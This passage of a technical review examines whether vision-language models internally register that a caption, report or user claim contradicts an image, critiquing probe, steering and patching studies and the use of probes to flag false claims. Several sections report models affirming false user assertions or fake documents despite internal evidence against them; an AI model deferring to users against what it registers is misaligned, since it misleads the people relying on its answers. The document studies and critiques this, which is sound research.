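VELens asks open questions, and the recoloured-object study uses images that conflict with learned expectations, so neither tests a user's claim. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) came closer to this in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* They showed models a photograph of a bird with a false caption such as "This is a blue bird", then asked for the bird's colour in the image and offered five options.

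When captions gave the wrong colour for a bird, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the colour in the image 59.4 percent of the time. When captions misnamed the main object in another set of photographs, such as "a photo of a cat" for a dog, it gave the right object 91.7 percent of the time. Some of the difference is because the model is not very good at naming the birds' colours even without a caption.

Hua and colleagues trained linear probes to tell matching captions from false ones. In the final layers, accuracy was close to 100 percent on four datasets about objects but lower on the bird dataset, the only one with false colours. On the object photographs for which they describe the layers in detail, the accuracy of these probes peaked in later layers than that of probes for the content of the image or caption alone. This is consistent with a model first representing the image and the claim, then comparing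 them.

They also tested the probes on classes left out of training. In the middle layers, the probes did about as well on these as on the training classes, which suggests that the probes had learned something general about mismatches. A caption differs from a user's assertion, though, because the question made clear that the model should answer from the image, not the caption.

If the image comes first in the prompt, VELens's AUROCs should carry over to assertions about the same objects and values, because VELens would give "green" the same score whether the user asks for a car's colour or insists that it is green. VELens would still need a box around the car, which a user doesn't supply, and a closed list of alternative values, which exists for colours but not for a claim that a shirt is striped.

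The shares of 84.4 and 70.0 percent would not carry over directly, since they describe errors on neutral questions. A user's false claim would cause errors on different images, including many that the model would otherwise have answered correctly. The hidden states probably encode the evidence for most of those images, so the share could well be higher.

A claim placed before the image may change the visual tokens. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, an opening instruction to focus on colour made Qwen2.5-VL-7B's tokens for simple shapes encode colour more strongly, and an instruction to focus on shape did the same for shape. A false claim that a red shape is green might weaken the tokens' evidence for red or add evidence for green, but the experiments didn't include a false claim.

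In the recoloured-object study, the question named no colour, so any information about blue had to come from the image. When the prompt is an assertion such as "The car is green", a colour probe on the last prompt token may pick up "green" from the text instead. Training on crossed pairs would prevent this.

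## Whether a readable signal means the model knows the claim is false

Probes can detect some false affirmations, so the hidden states sometimes contain evidence against a claim that the model accepts. That alone doesn't show that the model knows the claim is false. There are at least three possible explanations:

- A hidden verdict: the model has settled that the claim is false, and its answer conceals this.
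- A weak sign: the hidden states contain a faint indication of a mismatch, which the model has not resolved either way.
- Unused information: the mismatch is readable, but it plays no part in producing the answer.

Each explanation predicts something different when researchers change the hidden states or the prompt.

| Test | Hidden verdict | Weak sign | Unused information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy on false affirmations | High | Slightly better than guessing | High or low |
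| Strengthening the signal | The model rejects the claim | The model hedges, or rejects a few more claims | The answer stays the same |
| Removing the reason to agree | The model rejects the claim | The answer varies with the wording | The model still affirms |

A model's answers alone can't show whether it knows a claim is false. In Wang and colleagues' test, models often accepted questions that presupposed an object, even though they had denied the object was there when asked directly. They may have known it was absent both times, but the two questions are separate runs, and a model may check for the object only when asked about it.

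### Chest X-rays with the wrong report

*Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, from November 2026, tries to determine whether a readable signal is a hidden verdict or only weak evidence that the claim is false. The researchers gave four models a chest X-ray with a written report and asked whether the image supported the report. Each model had to begin its answer with "supports", "contradicts" or "inconclusive".

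The researchers paired 738 X-rays with their true reports. They also made three mismatched sets, pairing 257 normal X-rays with reports of disease, 481 abnormal X-rays with normal reports, and 234 abnormal X-rays with the most similar normal report. No model answered "contradicts" in any mismatched case. The table gives each answer's percentage range across the three mismatched sets and the AUROC of a linear probe.

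| Model | Supports | Inconclusive | Invalid | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21–39 | 0 | 61–79 | 0.650 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 49–74 | 0 | 26–51 | 0.647 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 99–100 | 0–1 | 0 | 0.654 |
| InternVL2-8B | 79–99 | 0–15 | 0–6 | 0.638 |

Invalid answers were those that did not follow the format, for example because they repeated the list of options. The smaller LLaVA never answered "contradicts" for normal X-rays with reports of disease, but it gave so many invalid answers that this result is based on only about 55 usable ones.

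The probe used the last token's hidden state at the second-to-last layer and separated the 738 true reports from the first two mismatched sets. For comparison, BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, had AUROCs of 0.531 and 0.595 in two tests. The researchers conclude that the models register the mismatch and that the signal goes beyond what a simple image-text matcher can detect.

The numbers of cases suggest a simpler explanation. Since 257 and 481 add up to 738, each X-ray apparently occurs once with its true report and once with a false one. The images are therefore balanced, but the reports are not. Among the mismatched cases, 481 of 738 reports (65 percent) are normal, compared with 257 of 738 (35 percent) among the matched ones. A probe that detected only whether the report was normal, ignoring the X-ray, would have an AUROC of

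(1 + 0.652 − 0.348) / 2 = 0.652.

The four probes scored between 0.638 and 0.654, which is what one would expect if they had learned nothing about the image. Beating BiomedCLIP doesn't rule this out, because the researchers used BiomedCLIP's similarity score directly, without training it on these labels. They recommend a text-only control for future work. Using equal numbers of normal and abnormal X-rays would also remove this shortcut.

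### Steering and forced choice

The researchers then tried steering InternVL2-8B, which means adding a multiple of a direction to its hidden states while it answers. The direction was the mean hidden state of the mismatched cases minus that of the matched cases. They reasoned that if the model were concealing a verdict, strengthening this direction should make it answer "contradicts".

It never did, at any of seven steering strengths. Between no steering and the strongest steering, "supports" fell from 89.8 to 83.1 percent and "inconclusive" rose from 8.5 to 16.9 percent. These percentages fit a sample of 59 cases, in which "inconclusive" would have risen from 5 to 10. The researchers interpret this shift as a sign of uncertainty, but they report no comparison with steering in a random direction, so disturbing the model in other ways could also make it hedge more.

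There are two more reasons to doubt the steering result. First, mismatched cases contain more normal reports, so the direction partly points from reports of disease to normal reports, and strengthening it does not necessarily strengthen any signal of conflict. Second, the researchers steered layers 25 to 31 of 32, which may be too late to have much effect. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues steered the same model towards the visible colour of recoloured objects, accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points at layer 3, but by 0 at layer 19 and 0.3 at layer 26.

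In the forced-choice test, the researchers removed the "inconclusive" option. InternVL2-8B then answered "contradicts" for 3.0 percent of the normal X-rays with reports of disease, none of the abnormal X-rays with normal reports, and 1.3 percent of the matched cases. This was therefore not enough to make the model reject most false reports. The model might still judge them false internally, because removing an option leaves in place whatever makes its answers follow the report.

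The other measurements provide little support for the uncertainty explanation. An unresolved conflict should spread out the model's output probabilities, but their spread hardly distinguished mismatched from matched cases (AUROC 0.466, p = 0.242). Attention from the text to the image was slightly lower in mismatched cases (AUROC 0.438, p = 0.033). The researchers interpret this as the model suppressing the image, but the difference may also arise because normal reports and reports of disease draw different amounts of attention to the image. Swapping the visual tokens between matched and mismatched cases changed a mismatch score by at most about 0.015.

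It is also unclear whether these models would ever answer "contradicts" in this format. Qwen2-VL almost always answered "supports" and rarely hedged, which looks more like a default answer than uncertainty. A simple check would be to pair a chest X-ray with an obviously wrong report, such as one about a broken ankle. The researchers say such a check of the models' abilities is still needed, and that their interpretation is strongest for InternVL2-8B. The study shows that four fairly old models failed to contradict false reports, but it leaves all three explanations open.

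### Models that reject a document and adopt its answer

Other medical models do express disagreement when a user asserts something false. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked four models 400 yes/no questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images. After each correct answer, a scripted user asserted the opposite for up to ten turns. In half the conversations, the user also attached a fake prescription with the wrong answer in its "Diagnosis" field.

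When the system prompt didn't mention that the documents were synthetic, the models abandoned 80.1 percent of their correct answers. In 915 of the 3,232 conversations with a prescription, a model dismissed the document as evidence while keeping its correct answer. It later switched to the wrong answer in 362 of these (40 percent). The switch rate was 11 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B and 77 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In 116 cases, Qwen2.5-VL-7B dismissed the prescription and adopted the prescription's answer in the same reply.

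These models openly objected to the document, but their answers often did not reflect the objection. The study included no probe, and dismissing a prescription is different from being sure what a scan shows. Still, the study suggests that a model's failure to contradict a claim in one format, such as the three fixed labels in the X-ray study, is weak evidence about what it could say in another.

One result fits the prediction that a model will answer correctly once it has less reason to agree. Ahmed and colleagues added text to the system prompt stating that all documents were synthetic and that no answer affected real care. When the user claimed the authority of specialists but attached no document, Qwen3-VL-8B abandoned its answer 47.3 percent of the time with this text, down from 77.8 percent without it. The scan was the same, so the model must often have had enough information to keep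 its correct answer. But the same text raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate from 91.1 to 98.1 percent.

### Evidence from text-only models

The most direct argument that models register an error and agree anyway comes from research on text. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studied twelve language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey looked for the attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer, whose output differed most between true and false statements. Pandey also looked for the heads whose output differed most between users with right and wrong opinions. Between 40 and 87 percent of the top heads were the same in both searches.

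Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with false opinions from 28 to 81 percent, while its accuracy in judging facts only went from 69 to 70 percent. Pandey concludes that these heads control deference and that the model still has the knowledge. But if they carried the model's only signal that a statement is false, its factual accuracy should have dropped too, so the model must have another way to judge facts. A similar result for Qwen3-8B is weaker evidence, since its accuracy was 50 percent before and after, which is chance if the task was to tell true statements from false ones.

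Silencing the heads made agreement more common, so the heads normally restrain it. This suggests a fourth explanation for false affirmations, that the signal makes the model less likely to affirm the claim but other influences outweigh it. This explanation also fits Kim and colleagues' finding that LLaVA rejected somewhat fewer false descriptions when they switched off certain neurons.

Pandey also trained two models to agree less with false opinions. The training reduced such agreement by 93 percent in Mistral-7B and 46 percent in Gemma-2-2B, but the probes' AUROC changed by less than 0.05. A probe can therefore remain nearly as accurate after a model's behaviour changes substantially. Pandey uses the word "lying" only for a measurable difference between true and false assertions, and makes no claim about intent. It is unknown whether the same heads respond when a claim conflicts with an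 image.

### The correct answer in the middle layers

Information is decodable if a probe or the logit lens can recover it, and used if changing it would change the model's answer. *Line of Sight* (2025) notes that probes often find features that have no effect on the output, so it tests features by steering. Hong and Quan don't claim that their models use the blank-image signal.

In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) examined both properties on POPE's adversarial questions. For each of three models, Zhang collected 200 wrong answers and applied the logit lens to the last text token. The correct answer counted as encoded if it was the most probable word at any layer in a chosen range, which was layers 12 to 24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

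By this measure, the middle layers encoded the correct answer in 74.5 percent of LLaVA's errors, 91.0 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's and 68.5 percent of InternVL3-8B's. This seems to show that the models usually had the right answer and lost it. The result looks very different when split by the type of error:

| Model's wrong answer | Object in the image | Correct answer found in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
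| "No" | Present | 95 to 100 percent of errors |
| "Yes" | Absent | Under 5 percent of errors |

In both rows, the middle layers mostly decoded to "yes", which is correct when the model has missed an object and wrong when it has affirmed an absent one. A logit lens that always produced "yes" would give almost the same table. The overall rates of 68 to 91 percent therefore mainly reflect the share of errors in which the model answered "no". For false affirmations, the lens almost never produced the right answer.

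Another of Zhang's experiments fits this explanation. Adding LLaVA's layer-12 scores for each word to its final scores corrected 122 of 142 wrong "no" answers and none of 51 wrong "yes" answers, going by Zhang's definitions of the two error categories. If layer 12 scores "yes" higher than "no" whatever the image shows, adding its scores can correct only the wrong "no" answers. Confirming this would require checking whether the middle layers also score "yes" higher when the model correctly answers "no" about an absent object.

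A trained probe might still find a signal that the object is absent where the logit lens gives "yes", because the lens shows only which word the hidden state favours, while a probe can use any direction in that state. For example, Kim and colleagues' detector identified many of LLaVA's false "yes" answers to the same kind of question.

### Why Zhang's categories are unreliable

Zhang sorts the errors into three categories. An error is "prior-override" if the wrong answer matches the model's general leaning towards "yes" or "no". Zhang describes LLaVA as leaning towards "yes" and the other two models towards "no". The remaining errors are "encoded but disconnected" if the middle layers contained the correct answer, and "perception failure" if they did not.

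The published counts don't fit these definitions. For InternVL3, 100 of the 200 errors are perception failures, so the middle layers could have contained the correct answer in at most 50 percent of errors, not the reported 68.5 percent. For Qwen, the 24 perception failures imply at most 88 percent, not the reported 91.0 percent. The paper also classifies wrong "yes" answers as prior-override in every model, though in a model that leans towards "no" this category should contain the wrong "no" answers.

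LLaVA's 148 encoded-but-disconnected errors are all "no" answers by definition. They would make up 74 percent of its errors, although the model supposedly leans towards "yes". In Kim and colleagues' test of LLaVA on adversarial POPE, about 77 percent of the errors were false "yes" answers. Different prompts or samples may explain the discrepancy, but Zhang may also have swapped the labels for this model. If so, LLaVA's middle layers would favour "no" for nearly all errors, which would still be little evidence about whether they distinguish absent from present objects. The shares of the three categories are best ignored.

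### A patching test that could hardly succeed

Zhang also used activation patching to test whether the models use the information in their middle layers. For each error, Zhang inserted a hidden state from a question the model had answered correctly, at the same layer and position. The positions were the start of the sequence, the last visual token and the last text token. A patch counted as successful if it corrected the answer.

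Even at the best combination of layer and position, the patch corrected 0 of 50 errors in LLaVA, 0 of 44 in Qwen and 1 of 50 in InternVL3. Zhang concludes that the encoded answer doesn't influence the final one.

The design makes this result almost inevitable. Suppose the model answers "yes" about a dog that isn't there. Zhang paired only questions with different correct answers, so the inserted hidden state must come from a question the model correctly answered "yes". The patch therefore adds information favouring the answer the model already gives, but it counts as a success only if the answer changes to "no". It would probably fail even if the model relied entirely on the replaced hidden state.

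Zhang chose such pairs to avoid copying a correct answer from one question to another. A better test would use crossed pairs. If the model wrongly answers "yes" to the claim that a kitchen contains a dog, researchers could insert hidden states from a run with the same image and a claim it rejects, then check whether its answer changes to "no". They would use hidden states from an unrelated rejected claim as a control.

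Zhang also patched individual attention heads. In InternVL3, patching one head in layer 20 corrected 13 of 50 errors. In a second sample it corrected 16 of 50, while random noise of the same size corrected 7 and setting the head's output to zero corrected 5. Some of the effect therefore probably comes from disturbing the model rather than transferring information. In Qwen, patching heads had no effect, but the reported size of that test is doubtful. Zhang gives 12,600 runs, whereas 21 layers, 3 positions, 32 heads and 50 pairs would require 100,800.

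### How much a single patch can miss

Patching one position can also fail in a well-designed test. In Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' study, only patches on many tokens changed the colour answers. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measures how many tokens a patch needs and at which layers it still works.

Researchers blurred, darkened or added noise to photographs until models gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions they had answered correctly on the clear versions. They then replaced some of the visual tokens' hidden states with those from the clear photograph. In LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder, replacing the 15 most influential of 576 tokens corrected half as many answers as replacing all of them. Reaching the same level with randomly chosen tokens took about 127. In the other three models with a vision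 encoder, it took 12 to 23 of the most influential tokens. Patching one arbitrary visual token, such as the last, would usually miss most of the information.

The effect of replacing tokens also depends on the layer. Replacing all visual tokens corrected 92 to 100 percent of these errors at the first layer tested and 0 to 2 percent at the last. Replacing all the text tokens after the image corrected 1 to 3 percent at the first layer and 99 to 100 percent at the last. In LLaVA, replacing the visual tokens had lost half of its effect by about layer 10 of 32. The range Zhang chose for LLaVA started at layer 12, where replacing even every visual token might have done little.

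For a few layers in between, correcting either the visual tokens or the text tokens was enough. The length of this overlap ranged from 1.3 layers in LLaVA to 4.4 in Gemma 4 12B. In these layers, damaging only one group of tokens might leave the answer unchanged, even though both groups contain the information. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found that text tokens alone can hold enough visual information to recover the correct answer.

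Bhutani and colleagues found that information can remain decodable from visual tokens after a model has stopped using them. At the deepest layer tested in five models, replacing the visual tokens corrected at most 1.2 percent of the errors, yet probes on the average visual token were still 79 to 89 percent as accurate on damaged photographs as on clear ones. The models had used these tokens earlier and moved the relevant information to the text tokens. Therefore, if replacing visual tokens in a late layer does not correct an error, this does not show that the model ignored the image.

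Steering can fail for a similar reason. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a language model along a probe's direction at one layer had no effect on the model's behaviour. The change was measurable at that layer but disappeared within a few more layers. When the researchers steered a range of layers, the change lasted until the output.

In other cases, steering along a probe's direction does change the answer. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) steered vision-language models from a wrong count towards the correct one and improved accuracy on all four datasets, though steering too strongly made accuracy worse. The researchers needed to know the correct count to choose the direction. The experiment shows that the output responds to this direction, but the model may not have used it to produce its original answer.

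### Readable parts and a correct decision

A probe may also detect the parts of a solution when the model has not put them together. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (October 2026), Dai, Wang and Xie showed models a grid of cards, each describing an item's cost, weight, colour, type and compatibility with other items. On most grids, the model had to choose three items that stayed within two budgets, included a required colour and were all compatible with one another. Each problem had exactly one solution.

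Gemma-3-27B read every individual card correctly but solved only 19.75 percent of the eight-item problems. Separate cards might be easier to read than a full grid, so Dai and colleagues also asked about each item while showing the whole grid. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered all of these questions correctly for 362 of 400 grids, yet solved only 5.8 percent of those problems.

The researchers then trained two kinds of linear probe on the last prompt token in four models. One predicted whether a given item belonged to the solution, and the other predicted whether the model's answer would be correct. With eight items, the item probes had an average AUROC of 0.685 to 0.729, and the correctness probes had 0.521 to 0.611. The hidden states contained some information about which items belonged to the solution, but little about whether the model would answer correctly.

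Both figures have simpler explanations. Cheap and light items are more likely to fit the budgets, so the first probe may have detected an item's cost or weight rather than a solution. The second probe had only 23 to 50 correct answers out of 400 per model to learn from. Dai and colleagues don't claim that the models had solved the problems internally.

They also tested where a patch has to be applied. They changed one wrong item to make it look attractive and kept the cases where this made the model answer wrongly. Then they inserted hidden states from the original problem, with those from an unrelated problem as a control. The table gives the percentage of answers corrected by the original problem's hidden states minus the percentage corrected by the control's, at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-VL-3B (counting from 0).

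| Positions replaced | Four items | Eight items |
|---|---|---|
| Visual tokens | 37 | 30 |
| All other prompt tokens | 36 | 22 |
| Whole prompt | 88 | 67 |

Replacing the whole prompt corrected more answers than the two partial patches added together. The information that determined the choice was spread over both groups, so testing only one group would have underestimated it.

To know that a user's claim about a dog is false, a model has to represent what the image shows and what the user said, and register that the two conflict. Looking up a word in the visual tokens, as VELens does, recovers only what the image shows, whereas a linear probe that succeeds on crossed pairs reads the model's own comparison of the image and the claim. If the probe also succeeds on false affirmations, the next step is to test whether changing that comparison changes the model's answer. No study described so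 far has done this for objects that a user falsely asserts.

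## Using a probe to flag false claims: thresholds and false alarms

A probe can flag false claims whether or not the model represents them as false, as long as the probe scores absent objects higher than present ones in actual use. Someone then has to choose a threshold and decide what happens when a score exceeds it. The system could override the answer, have the model process the image again, or warn the user.

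### Choosing a threshold

Researchers set the threshold on examples held out from both training and testing. Hsu and colleagues used 53 percent of their object mentions for training, 13 percent for setting thresholds and 33 percent for testing. They fixed the false-alarm rate at 10 percent and accepted whatever detection rate resulted. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* instead uses the threshold with the best balanced accuracy, which was 0.35 for Qwen3-VL-30B and 0.45 for Gemma-4-26B. Either choice is imprecise when the held-out set is small. With 100 true claims, a measured false-alarm rate of 10 percent has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and reducing that to 1 point requires 900 true claims.

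If the probe's probabilities are reliable, the threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that the object is absent. Flagging is worthwhile when

p × cost of a missed false claim > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm.

If missing a false claim is four times as bad as raising a false alarm, the probe should flag any claim with at least a 0.2 probability of being false. But the probe's probabilities depend on how common false claims were in its training data. Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of true and false claims gives a claim a 0.9 probability of being false, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one claim in ten is false in use, correcting for this means dividing the odds by 9, which lowers the probability to 0.5.

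### How many flags are correct

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. If f is the share of claims that are false, then

precision = f × detection rate / [f × detection rate + (1 − f) × false-alarm rate].

On VA-QA, Kim and colleagues' detector for LLaVA-1.5 flagged 77.5 percent of the false claims and 10.5 percent of the true ones. Both rates cover all claims, regardless of how LLaVA answered. If users make 1,000 claims and one in ten is false, the detector flags about 78 of the 100 false claims and 95 of the 900 true ones, so only 45 percent of its flags are correct. If half of the claims are false, 88 percent of its flags are correct. The last two columns of the table compare LLaVA's own accuracy with its accuracy when the detector decides every answer.

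| Share of claims that are false | Correct flags per 1,000 claims | False alarms per 1,000 claims | Precision | LLaVA's accuracy | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 388 | 53 | 88% | 71.6% | 83.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 78 | 95 | 45% | 90.5% | 88.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 104 | 7% | 94.7% | 89.4% |

If one claim in ten is false, the detector would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10.5 percent to about 1 percent, while keeping the same detection rate, to reach 90 percent precision.

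The 45 percent figure may be generous because it counts some correct flags on claims that LLaVA has already rejected. If one claim in ten is false, LLaVA would wrongly affirm about 52 of the 1,000 claims. The published totals imply that the detector would flag 30 to 52 of these, along with 51 to 95 true claims that LLaVA affirmed, so its precision on affirmed claims would be between 24 and 50 percent.

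False alarms are a bigger problem with better models because fewer of their claims are false. In Hsu and colleagues' captions, 28 percent of the objects that LLaVA-1.5 asserted were false, compared with 6 percent for the newer LLaVA-OneVision-2. With the threshold set to flag 10 percent of true objects, a probe on a middle layer caught 49 percent of LLaVA-1.5's false objects and 75 percent of LLaVA-OneVision-2's. Precision, the share of flagged objects that are false, would be about 66 percent for LLaVA-1.5 but only 31 percent for LLaVA-OneVision-2. The probe also tends to flag hedges and other mentions that assert nothing, and counting these lowers the newer model's precision to 26 percent.

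### Overriding, looking again and warning

Overriding is simplest for yes/no questions, where a flag turns the answer into "no". A false alarm then makes a correct answer wrong. The table shows that letting the detector decide LLaVA's answers helps when half of the claims are false but hurts when only one in ten is false. The benefit and harm are equal when about 16 percent of claims are false, if both kinds of error matter equally. With an open question such as "What colour is the dog?", a false alarm would make the model deny that there is a dog when the user can plainly see one.

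Running the model again on flagged questions takes more computation but lets the model reject the flag. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* tested this on questions that presuppose an object. When the probe flagged the object, the researchers reran the model with an added instruction to check whether the image contained it and to say so if it didn't. The next table gives Qwen3-VL-30B's accuracy in percent. Half of the test images lacked the object, and the "one in ten" rows reweight the same results to estimate accuracy when only one in ten images lacks it.

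| Images and share of false claims | No review | Review every question | Review flagged questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA-Inpaint, 1 in 2 | 66.8 | 86.3 | 89.0 |
| GQA-Inpaint, 1 in 10 | 90.4 | 88.7 | 94.2 |
| OBER, 1 in 2 | 83.4 | 95.3 | 95.6 |
| OBER, 1 in 10 | 96.7 | 94.9 | 95.4 |

When half of the claims are false, most of the gain comes from the instruction, which works nearly as well without a probe. The probe matters more when false claims are rare, because reviewing every question then lowers accuracy. On OBER, the probe wrongly flagged most of the objects that were present, so with one false claim in ten, even reviewing only the flagged questions would slightly lower accuracy.

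The second look limits the damage from false alarms. Qwen changed 27 of the 395 correct answers that were wrongly flagged on OBER to wrong ones, or 7 percent. If the system had declared every flagged object absent, all 395 would have become wrong, and accuracy on OBER would have been about 66 percent. A vaguer instruction to review the image carefully made only 4 of the 395 answers wrong, but it also corrected fewer false affirmations.

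A warning leaves the answer in place, so with a false alarm the user loses only the time it takes to check the photograph. But at 45 percent precision, more than half of the warnings would be wrong, and users might start to ignore them. Warnings also do little for someone who can't check the image, such as a blind person asking what a photograph shows.

Kogilathota and colleagues suggest two other uses for a risk score computed before the model answers: declining the riskiest questions, or sending them to a stronger model. A false alarm would then withhold a useful answer or use extra computation. Their probes ranked questions about attributes well (average AUROC 0.86) but scored 0.46 on questions about video sequences, where the models made the most errors. A system that declined the video questions with the highest risk scores might therefore refuse the wrong ones, although the test set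 probably contained only about 34 video questions.

The system can also change the model's processing when the probe's score is too high. *VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) weakened the attention heads that contributed most to the score, then had the model choose its next word again. This raised accuracy on POPE from 82.6 to 83.7 percent for LLaVA-1.5 and from 84.1 to 88.2 percent for LLaVA-1.6.

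### The verify probe

*Verify Probe for LLaVA-1.5-7B (hallucination detection)*, an undated model card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a probe that checks objects LLaVA has named in its captions by running the model again. For each noun, LLaVA gets the image again with a neutral yes/no question about whether at least one such object is visible. The probe reads the hidden state at the answer position after layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, and subtracts from each the corresponding hidden state when the same question is run without the image. Each of the five differences goes into a small neural network, and the final score averages the five outputs over three separately trained copies.

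The training data were 202,000 image-noun pairs from 50,405 COCO photographs with human labels. The test used 7,548 pairs from other photographs. The comparison included a 122-billion-parameter vision-language model that judged whether each object was in the photograph.

| Detector | Average precision |
|---|---|
| LLaVA's own yes/no score in the second pass | 0.718 |
| Probe on the original caption | 0.781 |
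| 122-billion-parameter judge | 0.826 |
| Verify probe | 0.876 |

To compute average precision, we rank all objects from the highest score to the lowest. At each absent object, we calculate the share of objects down to that point that are absent, then we average these shares. In the earlier AUROC example, the absent objects scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the present ones scored 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The absent objects rank first, third and fourth, so the shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, and the average precision is 0.81. With three times as many present objects at the same scores, average precision falls to 0.63, while the AUROC stays at 0.78.

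Average precision depends on how common false objects are. Random guessing scores roughly the share of claimed objects that are false. The model card doesn't give that share. In Chen and colleagues' test of captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B, random guessing would have scored 0.25.

The verify probe's average precision was 0.049 higher than the judge's, with a 95 percent interval of 0.030 to 0.069. But the probe had learned from COCO's labels which nouns LLaVA often uses wrongly and how the annotators apply each category. The card also gives an AUROC that compares only cases with the same noun, which removes the advantage of knowing which nouns are risky. On that measure the probe scored 0.937 and the judge 0.930, so most of the probe's lead in average precision may come from what it learned about particular nouns.

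The comparison with LLaVA's own yes/no score is better controlled in one respect, because both detectors use the same run on the image. The gap of 0.158 shows that a probe trained on the hidden states recovers information that the yes/no score leaves out, though the probe again had the advantage of learning from labelled nouns.

This result may reflect a comparison made by the small networks rather than by LLaVA. A linear probe can succeed on crossed pairs only if the model has already compared the image with the noun, but a neural network can make that comparison itself from separate information about each. Each network here has about 1.1 million weights, compared with 4,096 for a linear probe on the same input. Training a linear probe on the same differences would show how much the extra capacity contributes.

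*Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) reports a small gain from replacing a linear output layer with a two-layer network in its probes for Qwen3-VL. Those probes already had non-linear layers before the output layer, so the gain doesn't measure the difference between a linear and a non-linear probe.

The second question also changes what the hidden states represent. LLaVA may check the image for a bench only because the new prompt mentions one, so the verify probe doesn't show that the hidden states already encoded the bench's absence while LLaVA was writing the caption. This hardly matters if the probe is used only to flag false claims. The same procedure could check a noun from a user's claim, with the neutral question leaving out the user's insistence, but the published test covers only nouns from captions.

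### New images and new wordings

A threshold can fail on new images even when the probe still ranks cases fairly well. With the threshold chosen on GQA-Inpaint, the Qwen probe in *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* had a false-alarm rate of 69 percent on OBER. The researchers then repeatedly chose a new threshold on 57 pairs of OBER images and tested it on the other 58. The false-alarm rate fell to 39 percent on average, while the detection rate fell from 99 to 95 percent. If one claim in ten were false, precision would rise from 14 to only 21 percent.

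The false-alarm rate of Kim and colleagues' detector for LLaVA-1.5 shifted less, rising from 10.5 percent on VA-QA to 22 percent on adversarial POPE. Some of the false alarms on POPE reflect wrong labels in that dataset.

Ranking can also get worse on new data. In *VIB-Probe*, an ordinary hidden-state probe trained to detect wrong answers on POPE's popular version performed 32.4 percent worse on M-HalDetect, a set of longer image descriptions. In a separate test, rotating, blurring or changing the brightness of POPE images lowered the ordinary probe's AUROC for LLaVA-1.5 from 0.947 to 0.769. The paper's own probe, which compresses the attention heads' outputs before classifying them, fell only from 0.965 to 0.888. Users' photographs are often tilted or badly lit, so clean benchmark images probably make probes look more reliable than they would be in use.

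*Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) found that two attention-based detectors for LLaVA-1.5 transferred better from POPE to Pascal VOC, another image collection, than from VOC to POPE. The detectors had AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.87 when trained on POPE and tested on VOC, and 0.66 and 0.75 when trained on VOC and tested on POPE.

There is less evidence on new wordings. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues asked about an object's colour in eight ways, using the logit lens rather than a trained probe. In three smaller models, the scores changed across layers in nearly the same way for every wording (correlations of 0.95 to 0.96). The larger InternVL-26B was less stable, favouring the visible colour in 55 to 57 percent of cases with two wordings and in more than 76 percent with the others.

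Chen and colleagues found a prompt setting in which caption detectors that depend on an object's position performed close to chance. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested a linear direction for honesty in text-only models on paraphrased questions, and the direction's AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.59. An image probe might be just as sensitive to the switch from a question to an assertion. To check, one could train the probe on one wording and test it on the other, keeping the images, objects and threshold fixed.

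### Access, retraining and computing time

Only the company that runs a closed model can train probes on it. Customers can instead pass the text to a second, open model and probe that model's hidden states. *Grounding Probes* (2026) did this for text-only tasks. On a new dataset, its probes had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries. With images, the second model would also need the photograph as input, and the probe could detect only information encoded in that model's hidden states.

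Each model also needs its own probe. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 4,096 entries per hidden state and the 13B version has 5,120, so a probe for one can't be used on the other. The labelled examples can be reused, though. *Verify Probe for LLaVA-1.5-13B (hallucination detection)* describes new networks trained on the same 202,000 pairs, with an average precision of 0.883. An update to a model can change its hidden states without changing their size, so the old probe would still run but might be wrong. Its threshold would need checking after every update.

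The probe needs little computing time. Kogilathota and colleagues measured 10 to 15 milliseconds on one graphics card, less than 1 percent of the time needed to generate a 100-token answer. A second pass takes longer, especially if a caption names ten objects and each needs its own question. In *From Routing Signals to Selective Review*, reviewing only flagged questions avoided half of the second passes on GQA-Inpaint but just 16 percent on OBER, where the probe flagged most images.

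The verify probe requires two runs, one with the image and one without. The run without the image depends only on the noun, so a system could do it once per noun and store the result. If the image comes first in the prompt and the model uses a causal mask, the system can also reuse its computations for the visual tokens, so each further question about the same photograph involves processing only a few text tokens.
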